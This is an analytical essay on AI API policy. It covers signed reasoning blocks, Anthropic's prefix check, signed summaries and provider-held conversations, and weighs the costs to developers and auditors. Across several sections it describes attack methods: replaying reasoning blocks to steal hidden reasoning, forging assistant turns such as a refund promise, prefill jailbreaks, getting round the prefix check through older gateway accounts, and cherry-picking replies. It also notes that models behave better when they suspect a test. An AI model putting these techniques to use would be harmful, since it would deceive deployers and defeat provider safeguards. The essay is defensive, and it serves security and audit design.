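The seal protected a block's contents but not its context, so Green could send an intact block back in the wrong order, in another conversation, or from another account. The model sometimes visibly used what the block contained. Green concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI each probably used a single key for everyone, and advised both to stop blocks from working across conversations or accounts. Anthropic answered that it saw no security implications, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the result.

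*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) then showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning because the blocks generally worked across sessions, users and models. Providers had stopped this method by August.

They also proposed a repair. The simplest part is to include the user's identity in the data that the seal covers, so that the API can refuse a block from anyone else. To tie a block to its conversation, they would link it to the one before:

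link = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(previous reasoning ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

H is the hash, ‖ joins texts, and the salts are extra values that make the hash harder to guess. The provider would seal each link into the following block. As written, the formula includes the previous reasoning but not the messages between blocks, so it would detect a misplaced block but not a reworded complaint. The paper also suggests hashing the exact conversation, which would detect both, but warns that this could break compaction and model switching unless providers redesigned them.

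Compaction is difficult because removing one block from a chain changes every link after it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore settle for proving that the surviving blocks are in the right order, without proving that none are missing from the whole conversation. To check any unbroken stretch more strictly, they use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many blocks into one. A branch of the conversation would inherit the chain up to the point where it split off.

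One property the paper calls for, that the API never accept the same block twice, seems impractical. On a stateless API, an honest developer resends every earlier block with each request. To distinguish a continuing conversation from a copied one, the provider would probably have to keep a record. But without a ban on repeated blocks, as the paper acknowledges, a complete conversation replayed in its original order still passes.

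### Anthropic's prefix check

Anthropic introduced its prefix check with Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, as part of a feature it calls preserved thinking. The check covers the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message, so editing, reordering or removing a turn causes later thinking blocks to fail the check.

Blocks also work only with certain models. Claude Fable 5.2 can read Fable 5.1's blocks, for example, but Anthropic notes that Fable 5.1 can't read Fable 5.2's. On some models, blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, such as another account in the same parent organisation.

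Anthropic phased in the prefix check, starting with accounts created on or after 31 August 2026:

| Model | Prefix check for new accounts | Prefix check for older accounts | Blocks limited to one account or linked ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | yes | no | no |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | yes | no | yes |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | yes | yes | yes |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. An older account can opt in to the check on the first four models. If it doesn't, a block that fails the check still reaches the model, and since mid-September developers can have the API report the mismatch. They can then find which parts of an application rewrite the conversation history before moving to a model that enforces the check.

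When a block fails an enforced check, the API returns an error that usually identifies what changed. The developer can instead have the API drop the failing blocks and continue. Claude then answers without the reasoning in those blocks and may have to redo some of it, so Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap. The API always drops blocks from the wrong model or account, so they never cause an error.

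#### The stated reason

Anthropic's check is meant to prevent distillation, in this case training another model on Claude's reasoning without permission. The reasoning is encrypted, but Anthropic says someone could get Claude to print it by editing the conversation before a thinking block. The company describes industrial-scale distillation through thousands of fake accounts and warns that the resulting models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse. Limiting blocks to the account that produced them also makes collected transcripts harder to keep using after Anthropic bans that account.

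The account limit also protects privacy. A developer who shares a transcript can remove a customer's address from the visible text without realising that the encrypted reasoning repeats it. If the encrypted blocks work only in the original account, a stranger who finds the transcript can't use Claude to read them.

Neither reason concerns forged assistant turns, and the check does little to prevent them. It shows that the conversation hasn't changed since Claude produced the block, but not who wrote the conversation. Suppose the shop invents an assistant turn promising a refund and then asks Claude a question. Claude's new thinking block is tied to a history that includes the promise, so the block will pass the check as long as the shop keeps sending the same promise.

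A developer who wants to change the history later can also remove the thinking blocks. One fix Anthropic recommends for a failed request is to delete at least the failing block and every later thinking block, leave the rest of each turn in place, and try again. The edited conversation then goes through because there is no reasoning left to check. Claude loses its earlier reasoning, which matters in a long programming task but hardly at all in a short chat.

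For the same reason, the check protects against tampering only if the application ensures the blocks are kept. If the shop stores the transcript in the customer's browser, a customer who alters an old reply can also remove the blocks, and the API will still accept the transcript.

### Signed summaries

The prefix check conflicts with compaction when an application replaces the early part of a conversation with its own summary but keeps the last few turns word for word. The thinking blocks in those turns depend on the text that the summary replaced, so they fail the check.

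Anthropic's solution, in beta since 14 September 2026, is a signed compaction block. The developer asks the API to summarise part of the conversation, and Claude writes the summary on Anthropic's servers. The developer then sends the returned block in place of the original messages. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* compares this with two other methods:

| Method | Who decides when to compact | Can recent turns keep their thinking? |
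|---|---|---|
| Signed summary on request | the developer | yes, under certain conditions |
| Automatic summary when the conversation reaches a set length | the API | no |
| Summary by the developer's own code | the developer | no |

Anthropic doesn't publish the details, but presumably the signed block lets the API confirm which messages the summary replaced, so it can accept the thinking that depended on them. If the shop's code replaced the entire history with its own summary and kept no old thinking blocks, the API would again have nothing to check.

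The developer can also replace the default instructions for writing the summary, which is useful when the default leaves out something important, such as the customer's request to keep the rest of the order. But a signed summary may then reflect whatever the developer asked Claude to emphasise or omit. The signature shows only that Claude wrote the summary, so a biased one would still pass the check.

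OpenAI's version is harder for developers to inspect. OpenAI returns an encrypted compaction item that carries the important state and reasoning into the next request, and says the item is not meant for people to interpret. The encryption keeps the shop from quietly rewriting the summary, but also from checking whether it still includes the returns policy.

### How Google and OpenAI treat reasoning

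Google's thought signatures are encrypted forms of the model's reasoning, but Google checks for them in fewer places. Gemini 3 models attach one to a tool call, and Google's *Thought signatures* requires developers to return it with that call. If the shop's application sends back an order record without the signature from the lookup, the API returns an error. The requirement covers only the current turn, meaning everything since the user's last ordinary message, so the API stops validating that signature once the customer writes again.

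Google also documents a way to skip the check. A developer can put a fixed placeholder where the signature would be if the application needs to include a tool call that Gemini didn't make, perhaps because the shop ran the lookup automatically or another company's model requested it. Google strongly discourages this, and a guide for its cloud customers, also called *Thought signatures*, describes it as a last resort that will make the model perform worse.

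Anyone can skip the check, so it can't prove authorship, and Google doesn't present it as proof. Google compares a signature to a saved state that lets the model resume its reasoning after a tool returns. The placeholder suits that purpose, since a call from elsewhere has no Gemini reasoning to restore.

OpenAI offers encrypted reasoning items to API developers who don't store their conversations with it, including organisations under its zero data retention program. At least some of these items are tied to one organisation. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes how follow-up requests failed in February when the LiteLLM gateway spread conversations across several OpenAI organisations or regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The receiving side couldn't verify the encrypted content, and the error message included the organisation's identifier.

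That is hard to reconcile with Green's report, three months later, that he moved OpenAI's blocks between accounts. The two reports may concern different kinds of accounts or endpoints. Outsiders have to infer the rules from errors like these because, according to Panfilov and colleagues, no provider had described its cryptography in detail as of July 2026.

### Ordinary answers remain unsigned

A developer can still write ordinary assistant text on all three companies' APIs. Claude's API has to accept such text for conversations to move between companies, and Anthropic confirms that adding another model's turn leaves Claude's earlier thinking valid. The shop could add an invented refund promise in the same way.

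Google comes closest to signing answers. Gemini may attach a thought signature to the last part of a text reply, but the API doesn't return an error if the developer leaves it out. However, in *400 Invalid Argument with thought_signature on text parts*, a thread on Google's forum, one developer reported an error about a missing signature on a text part. It happened with only one of the models the developer was using, and Google's current guide lists signatures on text as optional.

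Anthropic also watermarks text from some Claude models, and it extended the watermark to three more in November 2026. A text watermark is usually a statistical pattern in the choice of words. It can suggest that a long passage came from a particular company's model, but a one-line promise is probably too short to carry much of a pattern. A watermark also wouldn't show that the passage belonged to this conversation, since a developer could copy genuine Claude text from another one.

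Answers lack a signature partly because the existing checks are meant to keep content from competitors, and signing answers that developers can already read would not do that. Signing them would protect against invented conversation history, and Microsoft recommended it for that purpose in 2025. No major provider appears to have done so for ordinary text.

### What a valid signature can't show

If a provider signed its model's answers, a valid signature would show that the model had produced those words in that context, but not that they were true. If the model misread the returns policy and wrongly promised a refund, that answer would still have a valid signature. The courier's note would be part of the hashed text too, so nobody could change it afterwards without making the signature invalid, but it could have been false from the start.

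The signature also wouldn't show that the text was safe. If a user talks the model into giving dangerous instructions, the model still wrote them, so the turn would be signed. Including that turn in a later request could make further harmful answers more likely, just as an invented turn could.

A developer can also request many genuine replies and keep the one they prefer. Suppose the model wrongly promises a refund in 1% of its replies to the kettle complaint. If the shop's developer requests 200 replies and the results are independent, the chance of getting at least one such promise is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Every reply has a valid signature, and the transcript shows only the one the developer kept. The provider could notice the 200 requests if it kept records, but the signature doesn't show that the other 199 replies existed.

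Including the earlier text in the hash makes one form of manipulation more visible. A developer can always tell the model to write a particular sentence and get it signed. If the hash didn't cover the earlier text, the developer could then move the signed sentence into a conversation where it looked spontaneous. With the scheme described above, the signature is valid only if the instruction stays in the transcript, where the model can see why it wrote the sentence. Claude's expiring system messages would be an exception, because Claude would no longer see an instruction once the message containing it expired.

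An old signature may also mislead. If the model correctly promised a refund last year and the shop has since changed its policy, the signature on that promise is still valid unless the provider includes a date or retires the key. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retiring keys for blocks that predate their proposed repair, but this also breaks paused tasks that honest customers want to resume. They suggest a transition period in which the provider issues new signatures to customers who can prove that the old conversation was theirs.

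### Gateways and older accounts

Many developers reach Claude through a gateway. Because Anthropic applies its checks to accounts, the result may depend on whose account the gateway uses.

When Fable 5.1 came out, OpenRouter's *Claude Fable 5.1 Migration Guide* stated that requests through the gateway were "not subject to this enforcement". Edits that Anthropic's own API would reject succeeded through OpenRouter, probably because OpenRouter's accounts were older than 31 August, though the guide doesn't give a reason. Someone with a new account could have avoided the check by using OpenRouter.

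OpenRouter has since changed its guide. Claude is also available through cloud companies, so whether the check applies now depends on which provider serves the request. Some providers already return the error, and OpenRouter warns developers not to rely on edits succeeding. It passes the error on and drops blocks only if the developer asks it to.

On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the age of a gateway's account should no longer matter, because the check covers all accounts. On the four other models, anyone who gets hold of an account created before 31 August can still edit the history and keep the reasoning. That gives older accounts some value to people who distil models, and may be a reason for Anthropic to extend the check to all accounts on those models too.

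Limiting thinking blocks to one account also works less well if a gateway sends all its customers' requests through the same account, because a block from one customer could presumably work for another. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a gateway identify the customer behind each request and let Anthropic restrict or ban one customer instead of the whole gateway. Anthropic could also limit thinking blocks to a profile, but it didn't mention this in its announcement.

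### A channel that only the provider can write

Even if a provider checks every signature, the model doesn't automatically receive the results, because ordinary software does the checking before the transcript reaches the model. If the provider accepts both signed and unsigned turns, it needs to mark for the model which are which, in a way that developers can't imitate.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden suggested a channel of this kind for a different purpose, which was to let AI companies make believable promises to their models. For example, a company could promise to reward a model for revealing that its goals conflict with the company's. Models have good reason to doubt such promises, because people control what the models see and routinely test them with made-up situations.

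Finnveden proposes an "honesty string", a piece of text that the company uses only when everything it tells the model is true. The company would announce the string publicly so that models learn about it in training. It would also filter the string out of API requests, so the string wouldn't have to be secret. The company would have to use the string sparingly, because if every real conversation included it, a model could conclude that any conversation without it was a test.

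Instead of relying on a string, the company could keep a secret key and have the model verify each message. Finnveden knew of no cryptographic scheme that a language model could check in a single forward pass, the computation by which it predicts one token, so the model would have to use an outside tool and trust that nobody had tampered with it. Finnveden guessed that protecting the tool would be about as hard as filtering the string.

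On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Being honest with AIs* objected that millions of people would want to misuse the string and that it would take only one to do so. Finnveden pointed to the filter in reply. But the filter can't stop someone from telling a model that a different string is the real one, so the company would also have to train its models to reject such claims.

The provider's software could check the signature on each assistant turn and put a reserved token in front of those that passed. As with role markers, the software would never convert typed text into that token. A turn without the token might be an example, an imported answer or a forgery, so the model could avoid treating it as evidence of what it had said. OpenAI could in principle use its own system messages to report which turns were genuine.

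The model would still have to learn to check for the token. Models often infer a turn's role from its style, so a promise that imitates the model's style well might influence them even without the token. A provider could test this by showing a model identical turns with and without the token and measuring how often it acts on each version.

A reserved channel also can't protect a model from the company that controls it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops Finnveden's proposal and points out that a model might suspect someone had manipulated its judgement of an offer. Filtering the string keeps outsiders from using it, but the model still has to rely on the company's record of keeping its word. On an open-weight model, neither the string nor the token would prove where a turn came from.

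## What each restriction costs and whom it stops

Signing is only one way to limit what developers write under the assistant label. A provider could choose among at least six policies:

| Policy | What a developer may write as the assistant | Where it applies now |
|---|---|---|
| Free authorship | any turn, including the start of the next reply | DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot AI, and Claude models older than 4.6 |
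| No prefill | any earlier turn, but not the start of the next reply | Claude 4.6 and later |
| Labelled authorship | any turn, but the provider tells the model which turns it didn't produce | apparently nowhere |
| Signed turns only | nothing, because every assistant turn needs a valid signature | apparently nowhere for ordinary answers |
| Server-held conversations only | nothing, because the provider adds each reply to its own copy | chat products such as ChatGPT, but no major API |
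| Verified rights | nothing or little for most accounts, anything for accounts the provider has checked | apparently nowhere |

Labelled authorship and signed turns need the same mechanism and differ only in what happens to turns the model didn't write. A developer can still quote an invented dialogue inside a user or system message under all six policies.

### Conversations kept by the provider

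OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer to store conversations, but all three still accept assistant turns from developers, so storage doesn't prevent invented history.

OpenAI's conversation objects last until someone deletes them. According to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, developers can add up to 20 items at a time to a new conversation, including assistant messages. They can also delete single items. The kitchenware shop could therefore begin a conversation with its invented refund promise, and OpenAI would store it alongside genuine replies. OpenAI could easily tell the model which items came from elsewhere, because it produced the genuine ones itself, but the same page says that assistant messages are "presumed to have been generated by the model".

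Google's Interactions API, its main interface for Gemini since June 2026, stores requests by default. Google's *Interactions API* gives the retention period as 55 days for paying customers, who can shorten it to as little as 7, and one day for everyone else. To continue a conversation, the developer sends the new message and the identifier of an earlier interaction. Google uses the identifier to retrieve only the inputs and outputs, so the developer has to send the system instruction and the tools again each time. The shop could therefore drop its returns policy from the instruction halfway through a conversation that Google stores.

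Developers can also turn off Google's storage and send the history themselves. Google's *Getting started* tells them to return everything the model generated unchanged. In the guide's examples, the model's reasoning has a signature, but its answers contain only a type and text, which anyone could write.

Anthropic's message threads, in beta since 2 November 2026, have a narrower purpose. Developers who opt in send only the new messages in each later request. Anthropic presents this as a way to make requests smaller and replies start sooner. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. If the shop's customer leaves to photograph the cracked kettle and returns ten minutes later, the shop has to send the whole conversation from its own copy. The shop can alter that copy, so threads that expire this quickly can't prevent developers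 from inventing history.

| Feature | Is it optional? | How long it lasts | How invented history can still get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stored responses | yes, on by default | 30 days | the developer sends a full transcript instead |
| OpenAI's conversations | yes, the developer creates them | until deleted | the developer adds assistant messages |
| Google's stored interactions | yes, on by default | 55 days, or 1 day on the free tier | the developer sends a full history instead |
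| Anthropic's message threads | yes, off by default | expire after 5 minutes, deleted within an hour | the developer sends a full transcript instead |

For now, these features save bandwidth and bookkeeping. Google says that continuing a conversation by its identifier also makes cached history easier to reuse, which lowers the cost.

### Privacy and changing provider

Compulsory storage would be hardest on organisations that have promised confidentiality to patients or clients. Some of them have a zero data retention agreement, which *API and data retention*, from Anthropic, defines as one where the provider stores no prompts or responses at rest after returning its answer. OpenAI offers a similar arrangement to customers it approves, and automatically turns off stored responses for them. However, Conversation objects are not eligible, and OpenAI warns that such features may keep data even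 when an organisation has zero data retention switched on. A hospital's developer who used these objects could break the hospital's promise without seeing an error.

For other customers, the extra loss of privacy would be fairly small. OpenAI already keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 unless it expressly authorises an exception, and organisations that normally have no retention must turn it on in each workspace where they want to use these models. Most customers using Anthropic's strongest models have therefore already accepted a month of storage, though that is still less than storing a conversation until someone deletes it. Signatures avoid the issue because they don't require storage.

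Storing conversations with the provider also makes it harder for developers to switch to another one. API Evangelist (2026), a blog on the business of APIs, describes the conversation under Google's design as a resource held by Google, no longer something the developer owns and can replay. The more an application relies on history it doesn't hold, the more it depends on one company's interface rather than on a model. In *New*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user similarly complained of being "platform-locked" and said that OpenAI provided no way to list stored conversations. Without one, an application that lost its conversation identifiers might be unable to find its own history.

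Shared formats make it easier to move conversations between providers. Alibaba Cloud's conversations API is compatible with OpenAI's and, like OpenAI's, accepts up to 20 initial messages. A company that moved from OpenAI to Alibaba could reuse much of its code and load its old conversations as initial messages. If Alibaba accepted only assistant turns written by its own models, it would keep out forged ones but also reject genuine turns from OpenAI's models. The company's code would still work, but its conversations would have to start again.

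Developers who hold their own history still depend on the provider's format. Google introduced a new structure for the Interactions API on 7 May 2026 and removed the old one on 8 June. In its guide to the change, *Interactions API* (2026), Google told developers who managed history themselves to rewrite the code that sends earlier turns back. Google is also giving them reasons to use this API. In the announcement of its general release, *Interactions API*, Çevik and Schmid say they expect advanced features for long-running agents to be increasingly exclusive to it, although the older API will keep receiving Google's main models. Storage is optional on the Interactions API, but a developer who turns it off can't run tasks in the background.

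### What honest users would lose

The cost of each policy depends mostly on how much an application writes or changes the assistant's turns. Nobody seems to have measured these costs, so the table gives estimates based on what each kind of user does:

| Policy | Data-extraction firm | Role-play app | Agent builder | Safety auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free authorship | none | none | none | none |
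| No prefill | low | low to moderate | low to moderate | high |
| Labelled authorship | almost none | low | low | high, unless the auditor can remove the labels |
| Signed turns only | low | high | high | very high |
| Server-held conversations only | almost none, with an exemption for single requests | high | high | very high |
| Verified rights | the cost of the default rule or of verification | the same | the same | low for auditors who qualify |

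Most of these rules would hardly affect a firm that extracts data from invoices. Each invoice is a separate request, so there is no earlier reply to sign or store. The firm once started the model's reply with an opening brace to get JSON, but structured outputs now do this better. If it uses example dialogues, it might have to rewrite them as text inside a message, which can reduce accuracy on small models. A provider that required storage could exempt requests with no assistant turns, since they contain no history to protect. This would avoid storing clients' invoices unnecessarily.

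Role-play apps depend much more on writing the model's lines. The person who designs a character often writes its greeting, and users may want to correct a line that sounds wrong and continue from there. A rule that accepted only signed turns would prevent both. The app could get the greeting signed by asking the model to repeat it word for word, but this is clumsy, and the instruction would have to stay in the transcript. Users could still regenerate a reply, even with storage, because an application can "fork" a conversation by continuing from an earlier identifier, as Schmid explains in *Gemini Interactions API Quick Start*. A label would do little harm to such an app, because a model can play a detective well while knowing that someone else wrote the detective's first line.

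Agent builders change the history to keep long tasks running, and Anthropic's prefix check already restricts how they can do this. Anthropic says summarising on the developer's side is probably the most common reason applications have had to change. A builder can get past that check by dropping old reasoning. Dropping old answers would not be a workable way around a signature requirement for answers, because an agent can work without its old reasoning more easily than without a record of what it said. The builder would have to quote the old answers in a user message. Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, handles thinking blocks automatically, so this work falls on the companies that build competing agents.

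### What auditors do with authored turns

Outside auditors look for ways a model misbehaves, and several of the studies described earlier depended on writing the model's words for it. Brůna and colleagues used supplied openings to test refusals, Pakhomov and colleagues edited histories to compare agents in otherwise identical situations, and Wang and colleagues inserted altered text to see whether models would notice. Without writing the model's words, an auditor might wait a very long time for a model to get into each of these situations by itself, and could not control what else differed.

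When Anthropic withdrew prefill, auditors with ordinary accounts lost the most direct test of whether a new Claude model's refusals depend on the first few words of its reply. Brůna and colleagues could run that test on Haiku 4.5, but nobody can repeat it through the public API on its successor, Haiku 5.5. Auditors can test older models instead, but Anthropic is retiring them. It scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the last generation before the ban, for retirement on 30 November 2026.

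Auditors can still write complete fake assistant turns for Claude and follow them with a user message. This tests a related weakness, but the model begins a new reply and so has another chance to refuse. Auditors can also study open-weight models, where prefill is always available, though a result for one company's model is weak evidence about another's.

The prefix check creates a different problem for anyone who edits a conversation that contains reasoning. An auditor can drop the reasoning that no longer passes, but then the edited version differs from the original in both the edit and the missing reasoning, and either could explain a change in behaviour. Dropping the same reasoning from the original makes the comparison fair again, but the auditor is then testing how the model behaves without that reasoning.

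Labelling who wrote each turn would inconvenience few people other than auditors, but it could spoil an audit completely. If the provider marked an auditor's planted turn as not written by the model, the model would have good reason to suspect a test and might behave better than it would in real use. Auditors would need permission to submit a turn without the label.

Access programmes for researchers don't fill these gaps. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes have mainly provided free API credits, which pay for requests but don't change what the API accepts. Anthropic's verification programmes give organisations that pass access to another model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic enforces the prefix check on that model for every account, so verified organisations face the same limits on the transcript.

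To replace what auditors have lost, a programme would need to let them write the start of replies, submit unsigned turns and remove labels when testing current models, and publish without the provider's approval. Deciding who qualifies would be awkward, because a company that picks its own auditors can leave out those it finds troublesome. Published criteria and an outside body to hear appeals would reduce this risk. A researcher with no institution behind them would probably still have a harder time than under free authorship, where anyone with an account could run the test.

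### Whom each policy stops

The people who misuse authored turns want different things, and a rule that blocks one of them can leave another untouched:

| Policy | Customer of a web app | API customer | Industrial distiller | Person running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free authorship | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| No prefill | little effect | blocks prefill, leaves invented turns | little effect | no effect |
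| Labelled authorship | warns the model about altered replies | warns the model about invented turns | little effect | no effect |
| Signed turns only | blocks altered replies | blocks invented turns, leaves quoted dialogues | blocks some edits used to extract reasoning | no effect |
| Server-held conversations only | blocks altered replies | blocks invented turns, leaves quoted dialogues | blocks some edits used to extract reasoning | no effect |
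| Verified rights | same as the default rule, unless the app is verified | limits wider rights to people who pass the check | makes fake accounts less useful | no effect |

The shop's customer can forge a reply only if the shop lets the browser supply the transcript. Anthropic doesn't let organisations with zero data retention call its API directly from a browser, so they have to run a server in between. They can keep the real history on that server, but it won't prevent forgery if it merely forwards whatever the browser sends. A careful developer can prevent nearly all the abuse of this kind that a provider's rule would prevent.

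Rules on authorship mainly target API customers who want dangerous answers, but these customers are also the most able to try something else. If the provider removes prefill, they can invent earlier turns. If the provider requires signatures, they can put the same dialogue in a user message, which sometimes works about as well and sometimes less well. The effect of labelling authorship depends on how well the model has learned to give less weight to labelled turns, which no experiment has tested.

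Distillers mostly want large numbers of genuine answers, so they have little reason to forge any. Someone who asks a million ordinary questions and trains a model on the answers can comply with every transcript policy in the table. Only those who want Claude's encrypted reasoning need to edit the history, and the prefix check already targets them. Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect distillation, and limits the transfer of reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. In September it reported few false positives among refusals it classed as attempts to extract reasoning, but gave no figures. A classifier with few false positives would burden honest developers less than requiring a signature on every answer.

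Since distillation campaigns use thousands of fake accounts, checking who is behind an account may hinder them more than any rule about assistant turns. But a thief who steals a verified account's key also gets its wider rights, and a gateway could pass those rights on to customers nobody has checked. Anthropic's user profiles, which identify the customer behind each request, could solve the gateway problem if a provider attached the wider rights to a profile instead of the whole account. Honest developers would face paperwork, delay and the loss of anonymity, and some hobbyists would give up.

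### The argument for restriction, premise by premise

The case for limiting what developers write as the assistant has four premises:

1. Authored turns make harmful behaviour more likely.
2. Honest developers have adequate substitutes.
3. The rule binds the people who cause the harm.
4. The harm it prevents outweighs its cost.

#### Do authored turns make harm more likely?

Most of the large effects appear in models that are old, small or poorly trained against this kind of attack. Prefill had little effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, and rewritten assistant turns rarely led three recent models to accept false facts. A provider with a resistant model may be restricting its customers to prevent harm that would seldom occur.

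But a model that resists one kind of authored turn may not resist another. The chatbots that Kaya and colleagues tested often obeyed forged assistant turns, and false records of success misled agents. The premise is true of authored turns in general, but a provider that wants to forbid one kind on a particular model should publish how often attacks of that kind succeed on that model. Without that figure, developers can't judge whether giving up something useful brings a real gain in safety.

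#### Do honest developers have substitutes?

Substitutes for developer-written model turns work for formatting and short introductions. But some uses require the developer to write the model's words, such as a scripted greeting, another company's answer, or an auditor's planted mistake. A substitute that doesn't let the developer write the turn can't serve these uses.

A defender of restriction can reply that such uses are rare enough to handle with exceptions, and that providers can build replacements for the common ones. Anthropic has done so for compaction, turn-by-turn reminders and changes of tools. But the timing matters to developers. The prefix check took effect two weeks before the signed summaries meant to make it bearable came out, and those were only in beta. A provider can claim much more credibly that a restriction has substitutes if they are working before it takes effect.

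#### Does the rule bind abusers?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and write whatever they like in its transcript. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 such models from six providers, mainly using 179 plainly harmful requests, many of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Every model was vulnerable to some of the prefills, and larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family. Hosts can add filters to a model's inputs and outputs, but someone running a model locally can switch them off. One argument against restricting commercial APIs is therefore that the rules inconvenience honest developers while serious abusers use open-weight models instead.

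How much this objection matters depends on what the abuser wants. Someone looking for dangerous information can use any model that has it, so restricting a closed model helps only where it has information or capabilities that open models lack. Struppek and colleagues note that closed models have historically been ahead but that the gap has narrowed. As it narrows further, restrictions prevent less of this abuse but burden developers just as much.

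Someone who wants an undeserved refund from the shop has to deceive the shop's assistant, because a model on their own laptop has no access to the refund tool. The same applies to an agent that can read a company's email or change its database. The existence of open-weight models is irrelevant to these attacks unless the company's assistant runs on one. The objection therefore holds for restrictions meant to keep knowledge from spreading, at least when open models already have that knowledge, but it largely fails for restrictions meant to protect deployed systems.

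#### Does the gain exceed the cost?

The amount of harm that a rule prevents is roughly

N × (p₀ − p₁) × (1 − s) × H

where N is the number of attempts, p₀ the success rate without the rule, p₁ the success rate of whatever method abusers use on the same API once the rule is in place, s the share of thwarted attempts that succeed somewhere else, and H the harm done by one success. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts, the rule lowers the success rate from 50% to 10%, and three quarters of the thwarted attempts succeed on an open-weight model. The rule then prevents 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 100 successes. If training had already brought the success rate down to 1%, even a perfect rule would prevent only 2.5. (All these numbers are invented.)

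Preventing two or three successes could justify breaking a great deal of software if each one meant usable instructions for a chemical weapon, but very little if each one meant a rude poem. The same rule can therefore be justified for one category of request and not for another. Because a ban on prefill applies to every category, this is an argument for combining a looser general rule with filters on the most dangerous subjects.

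Outsiders also shouldn't treat the provider's estimate of a restriction's benefit as settled. Developers, users and auditors bear most of the burden, and the provider may profit if the restriction makes customers less likely to leave or competitors less able to copy its model. A safety measure can still be effective when the provider has a commercial motive for it. But when two policies would stop the same forgeries, as signatures and compulsory storage largely would, the provider should have to explain why it prefers the one that takes control of the conversation away from developers.
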